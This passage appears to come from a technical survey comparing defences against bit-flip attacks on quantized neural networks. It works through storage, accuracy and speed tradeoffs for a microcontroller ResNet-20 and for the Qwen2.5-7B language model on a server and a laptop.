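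BITCOS would store the weights +1, 0, −1, −1 and +1 as the markers 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and a list of signs, +, −, −, +. If a bit flip changes the second marker to 1, the program reads the second weight as −1, and each later nonzero weight takes the sign that belongs to the next one. The fourth weight, for example, becomes +1. The error continues until the program restarts from a known position in the list. If the signs are random, it would reverse about half of the nonzero weights before that point. In plain 2-bit storage, the same flip would change only one weight.

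### A small image classifier on a microcontroller

Suppose a microcontroller has 512 kilobytes for the parameters of a ResNet-20 trained on a task like CIFAR-10. The 8-bit weights take up 270 kilobytes, so three copies won't fit. Aegis won't fit either, because the exits that Wang and colleagues added to a ResNet-32 took up 4.2 megabytes, apparently with 32-bit weights, and would still need about one megabyte at eight bits.

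Three copies of the binary version would fit easily, taking up 102 kilobytes in total. If an attacker has to make every flip in two copies, the number of flips needed rises from 89 to 178. RA-BNN takes up 243 kilobytes, and attacking it takes 1,150 flips, or 226 in the 2021 test of an attack that makes the network assign every image to one class. RA-BNN is also about one percentage point more accurate than the binary version, so it is the better of the two unless it is too slow.

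RA-BNN could be slower than the 8-bit network. Its grown network has seven times as many weights as the ungrown one, so it has to compute roughly seven times as many products. A 32-bit chip can compute 32 binary products at once, but it then has to count the ones in the result. Many microcontrollers have no single instruction for counting them and need about ten instead. A designer would have to time both networks on the actual chip.

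RA-BNN is 90.18% accurate, compared with 92.7% at eight bits, so it makes about a third more mistakes. If that is too many, LEAN with its error-correcting code is worth trying first, since it loses at most half a point of accuracy and needs no extra memory. However, nobody has published how long a microcontroller would take to check and repair the weights.

The normalization parameters need separate protection. ResNet-20 has 688 channels with four 32-bit numbers each, or 11 kilobytes. Including them increases the binary network from 34 kilobytes to about 45, which makes it six times smaller than the eight-bit network instead of eight. In RA-BNN, which is about 2.6 times as wide, these parameters would take up about 29 kilobytes. Storing three copies of them and one copy of the weights would take about 330 kilobytes, which still fits.

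### A language model with 7 billion parameters

For a language model on a server, retraining is expensive, and storing three copies of Qwen2.5-7B's 8-bit weights would add 12 gibibytes of memory, so designs that need neither are more practical. *Rotated Robustness* reports their overhead on an Nvidia H200 processing eight requests at once. The next table applies those measurements to requests with a 2,048-token prompt and a 200-token answer, assuming every generated token takes the same time.

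| Defense | Extra storage | Total time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.1 s | – |
| Rotated Robustness | 6.5 MiB | 8.5 s | 5% |
| QuaRot | 1.1 MiB | 8.7 s | 8% |
| RADAR | 3.1 MiB | 16.9 s | 110% |
| Forget and Rewire | 87 MiB | 20.4 s | 154% |

Rotation is the clear choice here, because both versions also kept Qwen2.5-7B working through 100 chosen flips. The better version depends on the requests. With 20-token answers, the increase would be about 6% for Rotated Robustness and 15% for QuaRot, so a service that mostly processes long documents would benefit from Rotated Robustness. QuaRot is simpler for a service with varied inputs, because it needs no sample text.

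Neither rotation protects the scales. Qwen2.5-7B has one 32-bit scale for each output of each linear layer, about 5.6 megabytes in total. Keeping two extra copies of the scales would add less than 0.2% to the storage and protect against any flip that hits only one copy.

A ternary model is more attractive on a laptop. At a memory bandwidth of 100 gigabytes per second, reading the 6.5 billion linear-layer weights of a model this size takes 65 milliseconds at eight bits per weight, which limits it to about 15 tokens per second. At 2.125 bits per weight, the limit rises to about 58. But an owner can't simply store Qwen2.5-7B in two bits per weight, and would need a model trained as ternary or a more careful conversion. The reason to choose one would be speed, since its resistance to bit flips chosen by an attacker is untested.

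The two-zero code would reduce the largest change a single flip can make to a weight, but existing fast programs may not support it. Georganas, Kalamkar and colleagues describe a graphics-card routine that uses one bit to mark a weight as nonzero and another for its sign, so a single flip can turn +1 into −1. Switching to the two-zero code would require rewriting that routine and measuring its speed again.
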